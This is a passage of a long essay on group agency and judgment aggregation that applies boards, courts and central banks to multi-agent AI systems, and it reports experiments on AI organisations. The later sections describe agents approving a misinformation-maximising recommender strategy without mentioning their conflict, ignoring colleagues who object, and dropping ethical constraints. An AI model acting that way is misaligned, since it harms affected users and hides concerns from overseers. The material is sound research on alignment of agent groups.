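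The group can avoid loops in its combined diagram in several ways. It can require more than (m − 1)/m of its members to accept each arrow, where m is the number of variables, by the same arithmetic as for several premises. It can decide on the arrows in a fixed order and let earlier decisions constrain later ones, although whoever sets the order may then influence the result. It can choose the loop-free diagram that differs least from its members' diagrams. Or one trusted expert can draw the diagram, and the group can average only the probabilities.

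For a single purchase, the easiest solution is probably to agree on the order of events. Causes come before their effects, so the arrows all point forward in time and can't form a loop. Machines arrive before simulations run, and simulations run before the design is finished. Adding dates also removes the loop between the reserve and the grants it attracts, because this year's reserve affects next year's grants.

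Even a diagram without loops can contain a causal path that no member believes in. Suppose the path from the reserve to a finished design has three arrows, from machines to simulations, from simulations to better candidates, and from better candidates to an earlier finish. If each of three directors rejects a different arrow, the group accepts all three, as it did with three premises. The group then has a means-end belief that none of the directors holds. Bradley and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which everyone agrees that one thing leads to another but each person believes it does so by a different route. No arrow gets enough votes, so the group concludes that there is no connection.

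The second stage has practical advantages. Each expert would normally have to give 15 probabilities for combinations of events with four yes-or-no variables, but nine simpler ones are enough with the famine diagram that Bradley and colleagues use. The agency can also give the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict.

But this method still has Nehring's problem, because the group averages each part separately and then multiplies the results. Suppose one expert gives drought a probability of 0.9 and instability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the agency puts the chance of both at 25 percent, although each expert puts it at 9 percent. So a group can adopt a subgoal that no member endorses even when all its members agree on the causal model. The method that best preserves their agreement about the causes can also lead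 the group to reject a conclusion they all share.

A member who rejects the group's diagram may also have trouble answering questions based on it. Suppose a director thinks that computing has no effect on the date, and the chair asks how likely the institute is to finish given that it has the reserve. The director might say 70 percent, because an institute that can afford such a reserve probably has plenty of money for laboratory staff as well. If the chair asked instead what would happen if somebody simply installed the machines, the director might say 40 percent, the same as without them. Bradley and colleagues call the first reading of the question evidential and the second causal, and add a third, in which the director answers as if the group's diagram were correct. The board needs the causal reading for p, and the chair should ask about the date both with the machines installed and without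 them.

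## Judging whether the group is really committed to the subgoal

Votes, split authority and averaged estimates can all put "secure the reserve" into the institute's minutes even though no director endorses the purchase. The institute may then intend to buy the reserve, much as a person might, or its procedure may only have produced a sentence. The difference matters to the supplier, which needs to know whether the institute will still take the machines in the autumn.

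The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs and intentions just summarises those of its members. If we say that the working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most workers are. On this view, the institute can't intend a purchase that every director rejects, but Pettit argues that it can.

### From a record of judgments to an intention

The argument starts from groups that have a purpose. Their members must judge what opportunities they have and how best to pursue that purpose. This usually takes discussion, so over time the group builds a record of what it has accepted. Eventually the group will face a new question that has only one answer consistent with the record, and most members may prefer a different answer.

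If the group followed the majority every time, it would act on contradictory judgments, and its actions couldn't all serve the same purpose. Members would lose interest in the group and outsiders would lose respect for it. Pettit concludes that groups with a purpose are under great pressure to keep their judgments consistent at the level of the group. He calls this collectivizing reason.

This doesn't mean that a group must accept whatever its premises imply, since it could also become consistent by giving one of them up. Pettit counts this as another way of reasoning as a group. But he expects such groups generally to accept what their premises imply, because one that always gave up a premise instead would become the laughing stock mentioned earlier. He allows that they may sometimes revise a premise or even remain inconsistent.

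The conclusion is about a group's habits, so it can't show that a group is committed in any single case. An investigator would need to know what the institute's board usually does when its premises require a decision its members don't want. If it has bought equipment, closed projects and turned down grants because earlier decisions required it to, there is good reason to expect it to buy the reserve too.

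Pettit then extends the argument from judgments to intentions, using the three workers who all reject a pay sacrifice. Once the premises have passed, the chairperson can announce that the group's intention is fixed. At that moment, no worker intends that the group give up the pay rise, or to play a part in giving it up. The workers will form such intentions later, because a group can act only through its members. But if the group's intention helps to cause the members' intentions, it can't consist of them.

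This order of events is also a problem for theories more refined than Quinton's. Michael Bratman says that two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends this because they both do, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The workers share no such intention when the chairperson speaks, yet the group is already set to act.

Pettit thinks being "set to act" is enough for an intention, because he judges a system by how it works, not by what it is made of. On his account, a system has beliefs and intentions if it keeps them over time and forms, drops and acts on them rationally, at least under favourable conditions. An organised group can do this even though it has no senses or memory of its own. Pettit treats a group's beliefs as yes-or-no judgments, so a board that averages probabilities would fit his description only once it had recorded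 a decision to buy.

Pettit accepts that the members' judgments, together with their willingness to go along with the procedure, determine everything the group judges and intends, so the group needs no mind separate from theirs. In his view, an organised group is special because other people can hold it to its word. An opinion poll may show that voters want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else, but nobody can accuse the electorate of breaking a promise, as they could a political party. He even calls such groups persons, though "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

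### How anyone can tell what a group intends

We can usually find out what people intend by asking them, without knowing anything about their brains. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that nothing similar works for groups. A person's answer is informative because people have special access to their own minds. A group can't speak for itself, and Flanagan argues that its spokesperson must work out its view from the members' attitudes and a rule for combining them, such as majority voting.

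But no rule short of dictatorship can both follow the members' views on every question and guarantee that the group's intentions fit its beliefs. Flanagan concludes that group agency isn't wholly rational, since some of the intentions we ascribe to groups don't fit the reasons we ascribe to them. We shouldn't expect groups to meet the standard we apply to individuals, but we can still expect them to meet a lower one, such as not preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

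A premise-based rule avoids contradictions because it derives the conclusion from the premises. Flanagan replies that consistency isn't the same as rationality. The rule settles in advance which judgment the group will give up, so nobody has to think about which one it should give up. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a "straw vote" procedure that comes closer to being rational. The group checks each new vote against its record and, if the two conflict, considers all the ways of resolving the conflict and votes on which to adopt. Flanagan accepts that an intention reached this way would presumably be rational, but points out that we also ascribe intentions to groups that don't use any such procedure. Appeal courts, for example, don't take another vote when their majorities turn out to be inconsistent.

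This criticism weakens the idea of a group that thinks like a person more than it weakens the idea of an unendorsed subgoal. If votes on the premises decide under the institute's rules, anyone can apply the rules to the votes and find that the institute intends to buy, whatever the directors think of the purchase. The institute's intention is harder to judge if the board never agreed on a rule. If the directors thought they were answering background questions and the chair thought the directors were deciding about the reserve, nothing settles what the institute intends.

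An announcement by the chair may not always settle whether the institute is committed to the purchase. In a 2014 article quoted in *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, Pettit holds that spokespersons have the authority to dictate what a group intends, and can't later excuse themselves by claiming to have got the group's mind wrong. So an announcement may bind the institute in its dealings with the supplier. But the chair has this authority only because the members accept the chair as their spokesperson, and they would presumably not accept an announcement of the purchase if they had just voted down the estimate.

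### Whether carrying out the subgoal makes it somebody's own

By Monday the finance officer has signed the purchase order. One might object that announcing or carrying out a subgoal is enough to hold it, so someone does hold the institute's subgoal.

The objection is right that the officer intends to buy the machines, so the claim that nobody at the institute intends the purchase is true only for a short time after the vote. But the officer can carry out the board's decision without endorsing it. If the board changed its mind, the officer would cancel the order without complaint, whereas a director who endorsed the purchase would argue for it again.

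Pettit also applies the word "endorse" to people who could object or leave and choose not to. In his sense, all three directors may have endorsed the purchase by Monday. But directors can keep quiet about a purchase they think is a waste of money, so the institute can't tell from their silence whether anybody could defend it.

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, asks why members would go along with such a decision. In Roth's example, which has the same structure as the pay sacrifice, three colleagues at Chicago airport end up committed to a train that none of them wants to take. If they board it, they seem to be irrationally acting against their own judgment. But each may have a good reason to board, such as wanting the group to stick to its decisions. Then their own intentions explain what the group does, and there is less need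 to suppose that the group has a mind of its own.

Roth thinks a social scientist who explains groups from the outside could accept some irrationality in their members, since people are often irrational. But Pettit seems to be addressing the members themselves about how they should run their group, and he can hardly advise them to be irrational. Pettit has since described group agents as something their members set up through joint action. Roth thinks this makes the members' behaviour easier to understand but weakens the case for group minds.

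The reasonable explanation is probably true of the institute. Each director may want the institute to keep its word, and may carry out the purchase for that reason. None of them accepts all the premises, so the subgoal is still unendorsed, but we no longer need a mysterious explanation for why they act on it.

Roth's other difficulty is about what it means to intend something. If you decide on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday, you don't normally ask yourself on Saturday whether to go, because you have already settled that. But Pettit holds that it is always up to individual members whether to act in the group's name. If the finance officer still has to decide whether to sign, it is hard to see how the institute has already settled whether to make the purchase.

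Roth rejects two replies. The first is that somebody else would sign if the officer refused. But someone would have to find and instruct the replacement on the group's behalf, so the same problem arises again. The second is that the institute can predict that the officer will sign, and that this settles the matter well enough. But suppose a university department decides that its chair should reconsider a hiring decision, and then everybody forgets to tell the chair. The department seems to have failed to follow through. If its intention were only a prediction, its only mistake would be predicting wrongly.

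Roth's own solution is that a member can act directly on the group's intention without first personally deciding whether to adopt it. This is ordinary in an office, though it sounds odd in theory. Most finance officers don't deliberate about carrying out board decisions, just as the cyclist doesn't deliberate on Saturday morning.

The examples of the cyclist and the forgetful department also suggest how to check whether a commitment is real. People who intend something usually try another way when the first one fails. If the institute is committed to the reserve, we would expect someone there to look for another supplier if the first pulls out, and we would expect the institute to turn down plans that would use up the same money. If the order lapses and nobody mentions it again, the institute was probably never committed to the reserve, even if the minutes record a commitment.

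### When members vote with the outcome in mind

The directors have so far answered honestly, apart from B, who could stop the purchase with a false report about the machines. Others who foresee the purchase may not answer honestly.

In another 2007 paper, on strategic voting, Dietrich and List distinguish reason-oriented members, who care about the group's judgments on the premises, from outcome-oriented members, who care only about the conclusion. Under a premise-based procedure, reason-oriented members have no incentive to misreport their judgments, but outcome-oriented members often do. According to the summary of this result in Claussen and Røisland's *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* (2010), the premise-based procedure gives the same outcome as the conclusion-based one when members are outcome-oriented.

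The earlier table with three premises, in which every director rejects the purchase for a different reason, shows how this works. The institute buys the reserve only if all three premises pass, so an extra No can only make the purchase less likely. Whatever the others do, a director can therefore safely vote No on every premise to oppose the purchase, or Yes on every premise to support it. If all the directors vote this way, each premise gets as many Yes votes as the purchase would have got in a direct vote.

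| Votes in favour | Deadline | Estimate | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors answer honestly | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Buy |
| Directors care only about the purchase | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Don't buy |

One dishonest vote would be enough to stop the institute from buying anything. A accepts the deadline, but if A votes against it, the deadline is rejected by two to one.

There is an exception if each director expects the other two to vote Yes on everything. No single vote can then change the result, so each might as well vote Yes too. This is also an equilibrium, meaning that no director could do better by changing only their own vote. The three would pass the premises unanimously and buy a reserve that none of them wants. The equivalence of the two procedures assumes that directors use the safe vote, which has no downside in this calculation but might lose them some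 goodwill in a real boardroom.

Strategic answers can also block the purchase under the institute's other arrangements. If A alone decides the end, A can reject the deadline. If the board averages its estimates, A can report zero for both the probability and the value, which cuts the institute's expected benefit from 0.25 to about 0.02. Claussen and Røisland suggest that this weakness may be one reason central banks don't set interest rates by averaging.

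An unendorsed subgoal therefore depends on members answering the questions about the premises sincerely, or at least not using their answers to stop the purchase. Many will answer sincerely, since an engineer who signs an estimate has a professional reputation to protect, and some people dislike lying. A director who votes on the deadline in January also can't vote strategically against a purchase that nobody will propose until June. Strategic voting is thus least likely to prevent unendorsed subgoals when premises come up at different times, and Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose will inevitably face such cases.

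Moen (2019) argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that strategic voting can also leave a group with false beliefs. Suppose all three directors know that the existing machines are too slow, but two of them badly want to avoid the purchase. They aren't sure how the others will vote on the deadline, so they vote against the estimate to be safe. The board then officially believes that the machines are fast enough, although no director believes this.

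Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, uses this to argue more generally against group minds. The argument starts from a principle of parsimony, that we should ascribe a mind to something only if we can't explain its behaviour without one. List and Pettit accept the principle, and think some groups pass the test because their judgments can't be inferred from their members' judgments. Moen replies that we can explain the group's decisions once we also know what the members want. Given the same judgments, a group of reason-oriented members will accept the conclusion and a group of outcome-oriented members will reject it, under either procedure. Whoever sets the agenda has further control, because they can choose whether the group votes on the premises or only on the conclusion.

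List and Pettit compare a group's members to the neurons in a brain. We understand people better by considering their beliefs and aims than by tracking their neurons, and the same might be true of groups. Moen objects that members, unlike neurons, are agents who try to steer the whole they belong to, and we miss this if we look only at the group.

Pettit had already answered some critics who treat group agents as useful fictions. According to Moen, he makes two main points in the 2014 article. First, a group can't speak with the voice of its majority, as Hobbes thought it could, if majorities contradict themselves. Second, if we can reliably predict a group's behaviour by treating it as an agent, then it really is one, because agency is nothing more than being predictable in this way. List has since taken the more cautious view that such predictive success is only good evidence of agency.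 List and Pettit also discuss strategic voting in their 2011 book, but they don't think it threatens their position. Moen thinks it does, because we can't make sense of a board that officially denies an obvious fact until we look at its members' motives.

Moen has a good case that we don't need group minds to explain what groups do, but it is less clear that this makes a group's commitments unreal. Suppose the directors vote honestly because they care about getting the estimate right. Their motives explain their votes, and the institute still buys a reserve that none of them endorses. To explain the purchase, we also have to mention that the directors accept a rule under which their votes on the premises decide what the institute does. Pettit can agree with all of that, since he thinks a group's intentions depend entirely on its members' judgments and their acceptance of the procedure.

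Moen also infers that members who vote honestly and get a conclusion they reject must have cared more about a premise than about the conclusion. But some of them may not have foreseen that their votes would lead to that conclusion.

### Evidence from courts, central banks and experiments

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests Pettit's view on the US Supreme Court. The Court sometimes reaches a result without a majority agreeing on the full reasons for it. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), for example, five justices agreed that residents of Washington, DC, could sue people from Maryland in a federal court, but some based this conclusion on one premise and the others on a different one. According to the paper, if later judges thought of the Court as a rational agent with a mind of its own, they should give its premises as much authority as the conclusion it drew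 from them.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* identifies 16 decisions of this kind and analyses the 14 with available data on later citations. An AI model, GPT-5, classified each citation as positive, negative or neutral. The study then compared how favourably later courts treated the majority-backed conclusion and each minority-backed premise from the same decision. One premise came from the plurality opinion, which announces the Court's judgment, and the other from a concurrence, which agrees with the judgment for different reasons.

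| Majority-backed conclusion compared with | Treated better | Tied | Treated worse | Median difference in score | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise in the plurality opinion | 9 cases | 2 | 3 | 0.034 | about 0.04 |
| Premise in the concurrence | 11 cases | 1 | 2 | 0.030 | about 0.01 |

Later courts thus tended to prefer what a majority had backed. The evidence that they prefer it to both premises at once is weaker. They did so in only 7 of the 14 cases, and the joint test gives a p-value of 0.073, or 0.21 if ties count against the claim. The study concludes that lawyers understand the Court through its individual members and don't think it has a mind of its own.

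Applying this directly to the institute would be a stretch. The Court decides its cases by voting on the result, and in every dilemma that scholars have identified, lawyers have credited it with the judgment that most justices preferred. It never adopted a conclusion that its members rejected. The voting pattern is also reversed, since majorities at the institute support its premises but not its purchase. If outsiders treated the institute as later judges treat the Court, they might take its deadline and estimate seriously but doubt its commitment to the reserve.

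Central banks are closer to the institute, because their boards have both ends and means-end beliefs. Members may disagree about ends, such as how much stable output matters compared with stable inflation, and about the state of the economy and how it responds to interest rates. They often still disagree after discussion. Claussen and Røisland report dissent at about 60 percent of the Bank of England's meetings, 50 percent of the Bank of Japan's and 34 percent of the Swedish Riksbank's.

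In one of their examples, nine board members agree on a formula for the interest rate but not on two of the numbers that go into it. Six members' estimates imply a rate of 4.5 percent or more, so a vote on the rate gives 4.5 percent. If the board instead votes on each number and puts the middle estimates into the formula, it gets 4 percent. Three members want 4 percent, so some members endorse this result. But the middle estimates can come from different members, and the board could then set a rate that no member endorses.

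Claussen and Røisland also simulated 100,000 sets of judgments. When members disagreed about two kinds of economic shock, the two procedures gave different rates in more than two-thirds of the simulated meetings. This figure counts any difference, however small, and comes from a model in which members' errors are independent. It doesn't measure how often real boards face the problem or how often a rate has no supporters. If members disagree only about the relative importance of output and inflation, the procedures never conflict in the model.

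The two economists' account of actual practice bears more directly on commitment. In 2010, they wrote that the Bank of England's committee published a forecast as its best collective judgment, but each member was individually accountable for their vote on the interest rate. Members therefore had reason to vote on their own beliefs even when these differed from the forecast, and the Bank could set a rate that didn't fit its published view of the economy. At the US Federal Reserve, members made their own forecasts, so there was no collective forecast for the rate to contradict.

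This gives Pettit partial support. The Bank worried about presenting a consistent position, as he would expect, and a review it commissioned discussed the difficulty. But the Bank didn't respond by letting the forecast determine the rate. A group can apparently have a clear purpose, a public record and a good reputation without always basing its decisions on its premises. So a collective forecast, or an engineering estimate that the institute's board has adopted, isn't enough to show that the group is committed to what follows from it.

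Researchers have tested in the laboratory which procedure people prefer. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon showed 1,092 people the judgments of seven administrators about an employee. To get a position, the employee had to meet two criteria, such as being young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee met the first criterion and four thought the employee met the second, but only two thought the employee met both. Participants rated whether the administrators should vote on each criterion or on the whole profile.

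The share of people who preferred voting on each criterion ranged from 35 to 52 percent. It was lowest when nobody wanted the position and the two criteria often go together, and highest when the position was highly desirable and the criteria rarely go together. People who found a single vote simpler also tended to prefer it, and this had a much larger effect than either the position or the criteria.

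In two later experiments, Bonnefon (2009, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*) gave the same people two versions of a problem. When seven experts had judged whether an employee was competent and whether the employee was motivated, 61 percent of 260 participants followed the separate votes and concluded that the employee was both. When the experts had instead judged whether the employee was incompetent and whether the employee was unmotivated, with the same pattern of answers, only 45 percent followed the separate votes. A second experiment with 244 people used "or" instead of "and" and found a similar reversal. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have influenced the results.

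The participants were judging other people's votes and had no purpose or record of their own to protect, so the experiments can't show whether a group is committed to anything. They do suggest that people's views on procedure shift easily, often towards whichever procedure treats the employee more kindly. If the institute's directors choose between voting on the premises and voting on the purchase only after they have seen what result each would give, their choice may reflect their views on the reserve more than their views on the procedure. A rule they adopted earlier, and have followed even when they disliked the result, is better evidence that the premises really commit them.

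Bonnefon describes a 1991 experiment by Kameda that comes closer to the position of an outvoted director. Groups discussed a case either element by element or by starting from their overall verdicts. Participants who disagreed with the group's final judgment accepted it more readily, and changed their own opinions more, when they had discussed the case element by element. Some of the institute's directors might react the same way, and one whose opinions changed enough might even come to endorse the purchase.

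## Tracing ends, beliefs and subgoals through a multi-agent AI system

A system built from several AI components can divide a decision much as the institute does. One component might set the deadline, another might work out what the deadline requires, and a third might place the order. All three may be copies of the same language model with different instructions and documents. Saying that a component judges or rejects something can just mean that it consistently gives that answer when asked, and need not imply that it has a mind.

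### Early proposals for giving artificial groups goals

Computer scientists tried to use judgment aggregation to choose goals for artificial groups long before language models could plan projects. *Group Intentions are Social Choice with Commitment* (Boella, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2010) contrasts two views of when a group has a goal. The summative view, which resembles Quinton's, requires all or most members to have the goal themselves, while the non-summative view requires the members to agree together that the group has it. Work on multi-agent systems had relied heavily on the summative view, but Boella and colleagues adopted the non-summative view and let the members' judgments determine the group's goals.

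Slavkovik (2012), one of the four, developed the idea in *Judgment Aggregation for Multiagent Systems* using the example of a crew of three cleaning robots. The crew should clean a meeting room if and only if nobody is in it and either the room is dirty or the bin is full. The robot that sprays the cleaning chemicals may have other goals, but it sprays because the crew has agreed to clean. In Slavkovik's logic, every member accepts that the crew has the goal, however that member judged the goal. In the terms used for the directors, a robot can carry out a subgoal without endorsing it.

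The crew might also collect recyclables. It should do so if, and only if, it can get revenue for them, there is a container for them and the bin is full. Suppose the crew decides each condition by majority, and each robot rejects a different condition. The crew then collects the recyclables although every robot's own judgments imply that it shouldn't. Slavkovik warns that an aggregation rule can lead a group to a goal that no agent endorses, and recommends rules that always follow a unanimous verdict on the goal. Cleaning the room doesn't carry this risk even under simple majorities because, like the directors' original purchase, it needs only two conditions at once.

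Slavkovik also considers when the crew should give up a goal. A blindly committed crew keeps its goal until it observes that it has achieved it. An open-minded crew also reconsiders when it learns something new about one of its reasons, but it can do this only if it has recorded them. A crew that has stored only "collect the recyclables" will carry on even if there turns out to be no container.

Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, keeps the majority vote but replaces the single "and" of ordinary logic with two. The first, written &, requires a single majority that accepts both propositions. The second, written ⊗, requires a majority for each proposition, but the two majorities can differ. Suppose the directors' rule is to buy the reserve if they accept "end & belief". Only C accepts both, so they don't buy. If the rule uses ⊗ instead, A and C form one majority,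 B and C form the other, and the institute buys.

Porello proves that majority voting never produces a contradiction if the group reasons only with the first kind of "and" and its counterparts. In that part of the logic, every contradiction is between two propositions. If majorities accepted both, they would share at least one member, who would have to hold contradictory views. The ⊗ rule comes from outside the members' judgments and constrains how the group reasons from what its majorities have accepted. It allows the group to reach a conclusion that only a minority has drawn, and a similar rule with three premises would allow one that no member has drawn.

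The notation is also useful in practice because it labels each group attitude with the members who support it. The institute's end would carry the label {A, C} and its belief the label {B, C}. When the group combines them, C appears twice in the resulting label, which shows that C accepted both. In the version with split authority, the labels would be {A} and {B}, so no member would appear in both.

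### How systems of 2025 and 2026 divide the work

Developers have mostly not built systems that vote on premises. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company behind the coding tool Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project, and that they wrote over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) compares the agents to a software team of planners, workers and judges. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as Lin's, writes that planners and sub-planners create the tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the workers don't consider the wider project, and each cycle starts afresh.

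In Anthropic's Research feature, by contrast, a lead agent plans the research from the user's query and creates other agents to search in parallel, according to the company's own account, which Willison quotes. Each of these other agents has its own context window (the text it can take into account) and condenses what it finds for the lead agent.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built two experimental organisations modelled on common designs. In the software team, a project manager receives a document with the business goal, divides the work into tasks and assigns them to coding agents. Each coding agent asks another to approve its work. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and "interns" email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal for the client.

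Some systems do vote, but on conclusions. In *SLMJury* (2026), three small language models each judge an answer to a problem, and the majority verdict is final. In another version, the models read one another's reasoning and judge again for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, the majority verdict is used. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent instead reads every other agent's response and draws a single conclusion.

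| Arrangement | Where the end comes from | Who judges what it requires | Who decides | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's coding agents | The project, passed down by planners | Planners and sub-planners | Planners set tasks, a judge decides when to stop | Split authority, if sub-planners take their tasks as given |
| Shen and colleagues' software team | The requirements document | Project manager and coding agents | Coding agents, with a colleague's approval | Split authority |
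| Anthropic's Research feature | The user's query | Lead agent, from its subagents' findings | Lead agent | One model sees everything, in condensed form |
| Panel of three model judges | The question | Each judge | Majority vote on the verdict | Conclusion-based vote |
| Representative agent | The question | All the agents | The representative | One model sees everything |

None of these designs votes premise by premise or averages probabilities and values, so the counting of thresholds and the covariance that inflated the institute's average will matter less here than split authority. An agent higher in the chain usually sets the end as an instruction, and one further down judges what it requires. A sub-planner told to "finish the simulations by autumn" can work out that this takes more machines, but its job doesn't include asking whether finishing by autumn justifies using them. The planner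 above it may have chosen the deadline without considering how many machines it would require.

Cursor's judge decides whether a project is complete, which doesn't necessarily involve checking whether the system should have taken on each of its subgoals. A coding agent that reviews another agent's work may likewise check only that the code does what the task required.

Neither pattern applies when one model sees everything and makes the decision. This lead agent can consider the end, the belief and the cost together, and then either endorse the subgoal or not. But it may not see everything. If a subagent finds that the reserve would help but thinks the price is absurd, it may leave out the objection to the price when it summarizes its findings.

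### Tracing one request

Suppose the institute hands the planning of its vaccine project to three components. The example is hypothetical, but its parts resemble the designs above.

| Step | Component | What it has to go on | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Goal-setter | Strategy documents and letters from the funder | "Finish the vaccine design this year" |
| Means-end belief | Planner | Engineering logs, the supplier's prices and the end, as an instruction | "We will finish this year only with the reserve" |
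| Subgoal | Writer | The two outputs above | A request to secure the reserve |

Each step looks sensible. The goal-setter's output correctly reflects the strategy, the planner's output answers the question it was given, and the request follows from both outputs. Someone who reads only the log will find an end, a reason and an action.

An investigator now restores each component's documents and asks it about the whole purchase. The goal-setter answers that the existing machines are enough. The planner answers that finishing this year requires the reserve, but at this price the institute should take longer over the design.

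| | Aim to finish this year | Will finish only with the reserve | Secure the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setter | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | No, given the price | Yes | No |
| System | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is the same split authority as in the two-director case. The split isn't visible in the log, which contains only the "yes" answers. The investigator had to ask for the "no" answers. The planner never had occasion to reject the end because it received the end as an instruction.

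The cost needs tracing too. The institute may have set a spending limit, and the writer may confirm that the reserve falls under it. This shows that the system is allowed to spend the money, but not that the purchase is worth it. If the log contains only the limit, the system has no premise about whether the purchase is worth its cost, so it can't take the planner's objection into account.

If the goal-setter reads the engineering logs, it may accept the planner's estimate, still want the deadline, and so endorse the purchase. It may instead accept the estimate but drop the deadline because of the price, which removes the reason to buy. Or it may still think the machines are enough. In all three cases, the system had already adopted a subgoal that neither component endorsed, but sharing the documents leaves the situation unchanged only in the third.

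### Whether the writer endorses the request

One might object that the writer endorses the subgoal. It wrote the request, and if the supplier asks why the institute needs the machines, it will probably give a fluent and convincing answer.

The finance officer who signed the institute's purchase order could do the same. The writer has the two outputs and an instruction to request whatever the plan requires, so its request shows only that it can derive the purchase from those premises, not that it would accept them if it were free to question them. To find that out, the investigator has to give the writer the evidence behind both premises, remove the instruction, and ask whether the institute should make the purchase. If the writer then recommends it, the writer endorses the subgoal and the objection succeeds.

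A component's own judgment is harder to distinguish from its role than a person's is. The finance officer can think about the purchase as a private citizen, but a language model always answers from some set of instructions, and "you are an independent adviser" is arguably just another role. A workable test, suggested here by analogy with the directors, is to keep the component's documents and general instructions, remove only the instruction to treat the others' outputs as settled, and see whether its answers remain stable. If they don't, it is better to say that the component has no view. The system can then still adopt a subgoal that no component endorses, as a council and a panel can when neither has an opinion on the other's question, but it does so without overruling any component.

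Shen and colleagues observed an agent approving a strategy that conflicted with its own work. In their software team, an agent building a news recommender devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Its approval is poor evidence that it would have chosen the strategy itself.

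### Copies of one model

Components that are copies of the same model will often agree if they have the same instructions and documents. If they agree completely, split authority cannot produce a subgoal that none of them endorses. The planner also accepts the goal-setter's end, and the goal-setter also accepts the planner's belief, so both endorse the purchase.

Fewer purchases lack an endorser if the two components sometimes agree completely. Suppose that with probability c they give identical answers to everything, and otherwise each answer is an independent coin toss. The share of purchases with no endorser is then (1 − c)/4, compared with a quarter in the earlier case, where all tosses were independent. This share is 12.5 percent if the components agree completely half of the time and 5 percent if they do so 80 percent of the time.

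Agreement among copies is harmful when they are wrong. *Augur* (2026) gives the standard formula for three independent judges who are each right with probability p. Their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so three judges who are right 80 percent of the time reach about 90 percent together. As their errors become more correlated, the majority's accuracy falls towards 80 percent. Augur, a system for rehearsing how people will react to product and policy changes, therefore draws its critics from a different family of models. A group of copies is more likely than a group of different models to buy a useless reserve that every component endorses. That is also a bad outcome, but the components' shared error explains it without any combination of separate premises.

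The protection also weakens once the copies have different documents. The goal-setter in the trace has never seen an engineering log, and the planner has seen the prices. These documents could explain both answers without any difference between the models. If the institute always sends strategy papers to one copy and invoices to the other, the copies may reject different premises nearly every time, much as the finance director and the chief engineer did.

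Researchers already build groups of this kind. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), all the agents share some search results, but each also has documents that only it has found. Most agents can't reach the right answer alone. In each round, an agent can share one of its own documents or none. A system that divides its evidence this way needs its agents to combine it, and they can do so without stating their objections.

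### Experiments that compare AI groups with their members

No published experiment appears to have compared what an AI system did with its components' separate judgments of an end, a means-end belief and a subgoal. No documented case has been found of a deployed system reaching an unendorsed subgoal by this route. The trace above is therefore an application of the theory. Several experiments have compared the decisions of AI groups with those the same models make alone and found large differences, but these arise in other ways.

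Shen and colleagues come closest. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. Ten were consulting requests based on conduct that US federal agencies had alleged to be unlawful. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market presence and better profit margins, which Countrywide Financial had achieved through discriminatory lending. The other two were software tasks, the news recommender and a policy for treating suspected sepsis in intensive care. Each task received one score for business results and another for ethics, which in the consulting tasks meant adherence to principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

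The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Part of the consultancy gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. But about 78 percent of the gap remained when the researchers compared only proposals that engaged with the request. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found those from organisations less ethical. With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings and was unchanged in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, while the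 two GPT models showed no general gap.

The transcripts suggest why. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed without considering ethics. Constraints tended to disappear unless the manager wrote them into a task. When agents objected, the others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to the objectors. In the recommender task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capitals, while 37 of 50 teams relied on the language model alone.

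This looks mostly like a missing premise. The organisation never asked whether the plan was acceptable, just as the directors' first agenda left out the cost. It may also involve split authority, since the agent that knew the goal and the agent that knew the consequences were often different ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody asked each agent in an organisation whether it accepted the finished plan, and some may have endorsed it. A single Opus 4.1 agent given the whole problem did usually produce a more cautious plan than an organisation of Opus 4.1 agents.

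*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) recorded members' own answers. In 480 scenarios about matters such as hiring and workplace safety, four agents on the same model each decided privately whether to proceed with a case, block it or send it for review. They then read comments that the researchers had scripted to hint that the group supported a particular wrong answer, without stating anyone's vote. After reading them, the agents decided again in public and guessed the other agents' private decisions.

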